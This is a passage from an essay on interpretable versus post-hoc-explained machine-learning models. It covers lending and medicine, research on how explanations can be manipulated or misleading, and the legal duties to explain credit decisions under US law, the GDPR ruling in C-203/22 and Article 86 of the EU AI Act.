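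People who can read a model can find mistakes in its data, a benefit that Rudin considers important and that benchmarks also leave out. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset, but interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved the predictions significantly. Explainers can also help people find such mistakes, as LIME did with the newsgroup headers.

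To find out how much accuracy it would lose with a readable model, a lender has to test several on its own data. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification, so the lender can't know in advance which to try. They also found that methods designed to produce very compact models took significantly longer to train.

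Rudin makes two proposals for regulators. The stronger would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The weaker would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker proposal is easier to defend on current evidence because it requires the comparison without assuming the result.

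The accuracy claim is weakest for images and text. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) finds that deep neural networks generally perform best where data are plentiful. For images, Rudin points to networks that compare parts of a picture with typical parts from the training data, such as the head or throat of a sparrow, and add up the similarities. By 2019 these were about as accurate as the networks they were based on. The sum is easy to follow, but the learned measure of similarity is much harder to interpret. A 2026 paper that Rudin co-wrote acknowledges that there is no known equivalent for language models.

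### Medicine: explain or validate

Many medical models analyze images, so a hospital often has to choose between a black box with explanations and one without. *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, published in *Science* in 2021, notes that a substantial proportion of the AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration are black boxes. Requiring explanations for them would in practice mean requiring post-hoc ones, which the article cautions against.

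Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*. They argue that current methods can't reliably explain a prediction for an individual patient, and that hospitals should rely on rigorous validation, on outside data as well as their own. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work. The trial in which clinicians used biased models supports this view, since heatmaps did little to protect the clinicians from bad predictions.

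Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, defend explanations against such criticism. One good reason to keep explanations is that validation can miss a shortcut if the test data contain it too. For example, a tree extracted from the random forest for diabetes risk showed that unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, lowered some patients' predicted risk. The same pattern was in the data, so the shortcut would have improved the forest's accuracy on more records from the same source. But the shortcut could easily fail in a clinic where nearly everyone sees a doctor regularly, because an extra diagnosis there would not indicate better care.

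Rudin cites a 2018 study of a network that looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays. The network was picking up the word "portable" on the image, which indicated the type of X-ray machine rather than the state of the lungs. Although Rudin is a critic of explainers, she concedes that the problem would never have gone unnoticed with an interpretable model "or even an explainable model".

Validating a model on data from another source can show that something is wrong, but not what. The newsgroup classifier's poor results on web pages were enough to reject it, and LIME's explanations pointed to the message headers as a cause. A hospital that wants to repair a model needs both kinds of information.

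The two sides agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report on a talk by Ghassemi, concludes that explanations should help people audit and monitor medical AI for flaws and biases. The two sides still disagree about whether clinicians should see an explanation of a prediction for the patient they are treating. So far the evidence favours the critics on this point, because an auditor has time to check a suspicion against the data and a clinician usually doesn't.

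### When the explainer has something to hide

Defenders of post-hoc explanation say that an explanation only has to be good enough for its purpose, usually debugging, scientific discovery or contesting a decision. Debugging is the best supported of these uses, because a developer can check any suspicion the explanation raises against the model and the data.

The case for relying on explained black boxes is weaker when the goal is discovery. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) compared explanations of the ten best models for each of 81 datasets. In one example, models with nearly identical accuracy ranked the same feature anywhere from first to eleventh out of 20. A researcher who had trained only one of them could have reported a finding that another model's explanation would contradict.

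Contesting a decision is harder still, because whoever explains it may not want the challenge to succeed. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish cooperative contexts, where everyone wants a better model, from adversarial ones. A bank that refuses a loan, for example, has no incentive to help the applicant show that the refusal was discriminatory. The bank also chooses the model, the explainer and its settings, and the reference data, and each choice can change the explanation.

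Experiments by Bordt and colleagues show how much freedom this gives the bank. On German credit data, a common kind of black box had more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. On breast cancer data, SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96 percent accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of a classifier trained on random labels, so a patient could not have told from an explanation whether the model had learned anything.

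A valid counterfactual explanation can help someone comply with a rule without helping them challenge it. Suppose a lender requires an income of 40,000 from residents of one district and 30,000 from everyone else, and refuses a resident of that district who earns 35,000. "We would have approved you with 5,000 more" and "We would have approved you at another address" are both true, but the lender will naturally send the first. The applicant then knows how to get the loan but has no reason to suspect discrimination.

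An outside examiner could check such explanations only with permission to run the model. Bordt and colleagues argue that the explanations are then redundant, because the examiner can test the model's decisions directly. In this example, changing only the address would reveal the rule. This is a strong argument against using the lender's explanations as evidence of fairness, but it doesn't show that explanations are useless to an examiner. An examiner can't try every combination of a hundred features and may need their own explainer to decide where to look. A written reason also commits the lender to a statement that a court can later compare with the model.

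Bordt and colleagues expect readable models to be harder to manipulate, but know of no research that tests this in an adversarial setting. A lender could still choose whichever of several equally accurate readable models best suits its interests. The two income thresholds would at least be visible in a published model.

### Definitions before methods

In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), including Rudin, ask researchers to decide what an explanation is for before they invent more ways to produce one. They do not ask for a halt to new methods, but they want every explanation method to have a defined purpose, stated properties such as faithfulness, an evaluation suited to that purpose, and a way for someone to act on the result.

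Researchers used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found that 77 percent proposed a new method, 11 percent formally defined any goal of explanation and 11 percent included a user study. These figures are rough because the researchers checked only 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 88 percent of them.

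They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explainers. About 77 percent found the explanations moderately or significantly helpful, but 44 percent did not know how to check their quality. Nearly a quarter had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it because the explanations matched their expectations. It is hard to know how much of the reported benefit was real, since a plausible but false explanation would also have seemed helpful.

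One objection is that deep learning advanced by trial and error long before anyone had a theory of it. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that predictive accuracy gave deep learning a clear measure of progress, and that explainability has no comparable measure. Their answer is convincing for attributions, where established tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. It is less convincing for counterfactuals, because anyone with access to the model can check whether a proposed change alters the prediction as claimed.

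### What the law requires

Only 9 percent of the people in that survey named complying with regulations as a goal, but the legal duties may matter most to someone who has been refused a loan.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B entitle an applicant who is refused credit to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. The regulation's official commentary requires the creditor to give the actual reasons, even if the applicant can't see what they have to do with creditworthiness. The creditor does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" can be enough as a reason.

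The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Bordt and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) would have to settle what this means. The court did so on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer known as CK a contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Yet CK's credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary on the case.

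The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. According to the CDBF's summary, *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, the company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, but does not have to disclose its algorithm. If it claims a trade secret, it must still give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. The judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), suggests that it could be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

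The ruling interprets the GDPR as it stands. As of July 2026, a proposal to amend the regulation still had to go through the EU's legislative process, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and rely on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Most diagnostic software is excluded because the Act treats it as part of a regulated product, a category Article 86 does not cover.

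It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 in December 2026. The Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July postponed many of them. The trade association Leaseurope reports that the new date for stand-alone systems is 2 December 2027, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the systems affected. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the requirements for these systems, so the delay may not cover it directly. But Article 86 protects only people affected by high-risk systems, and a lender could argue that this category has no effect until the postponed rules apply. Until then, an applicant refused credit in the EU has a stronger claim under the GDPR.

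The next table compares the three duties with what local explanations can provide, assuming that the explanations are accurate.

| Duty | What the person should receive | What an attribution provides | What a counterfactual provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| US credit law | The principal reasons for refusal | A ranked list of reasons, which depends on the baseline | A change that would have led to approval, which may omit a principal reason |
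| GDPR after C-203/22 | The procedure and principles applied, clear enough to challenge | Each feature's share in one score | The effect of different data on one result |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The AI system's role and the decision's main elements | Possibly the main elements of the score | A change that would have altered the system's output |

Neither kind of explanation covers what people did with the model's output. An applicant can learn only from the lender whether a loan officer overruled the model or always follows it.

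An accurate explanation can still fall short of the legal duty to explain a decision. In the example of the lender with two income thresholds, the counterfactual about earning 5,000 more is accurate, but it leaves out one of the principles the lender applied, that the threshold depends on the applicant's address. An attribution could leave this out too, because the address would get zero if the lender compared the applicant only with other residents of the same district. The lender would surely have to mention the address to meet the standard in C-203/22.

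A readable model makes these duties easier to meet. The small loan model approves people who have sufficient income and a clean repayment record, and the lender could state that rule in every refusal letter, along with the condition the applicant failed to meet. Rudin describes how this could work even for a model with hundreds of rules. If the model refuses anyone who meets at least one rule, such as "at least one recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades", the lender needs to quote only one rule that the applicant met. The quoted rule is part of the model, so the applicant can check it against their file and dispute any entry that is wrong.
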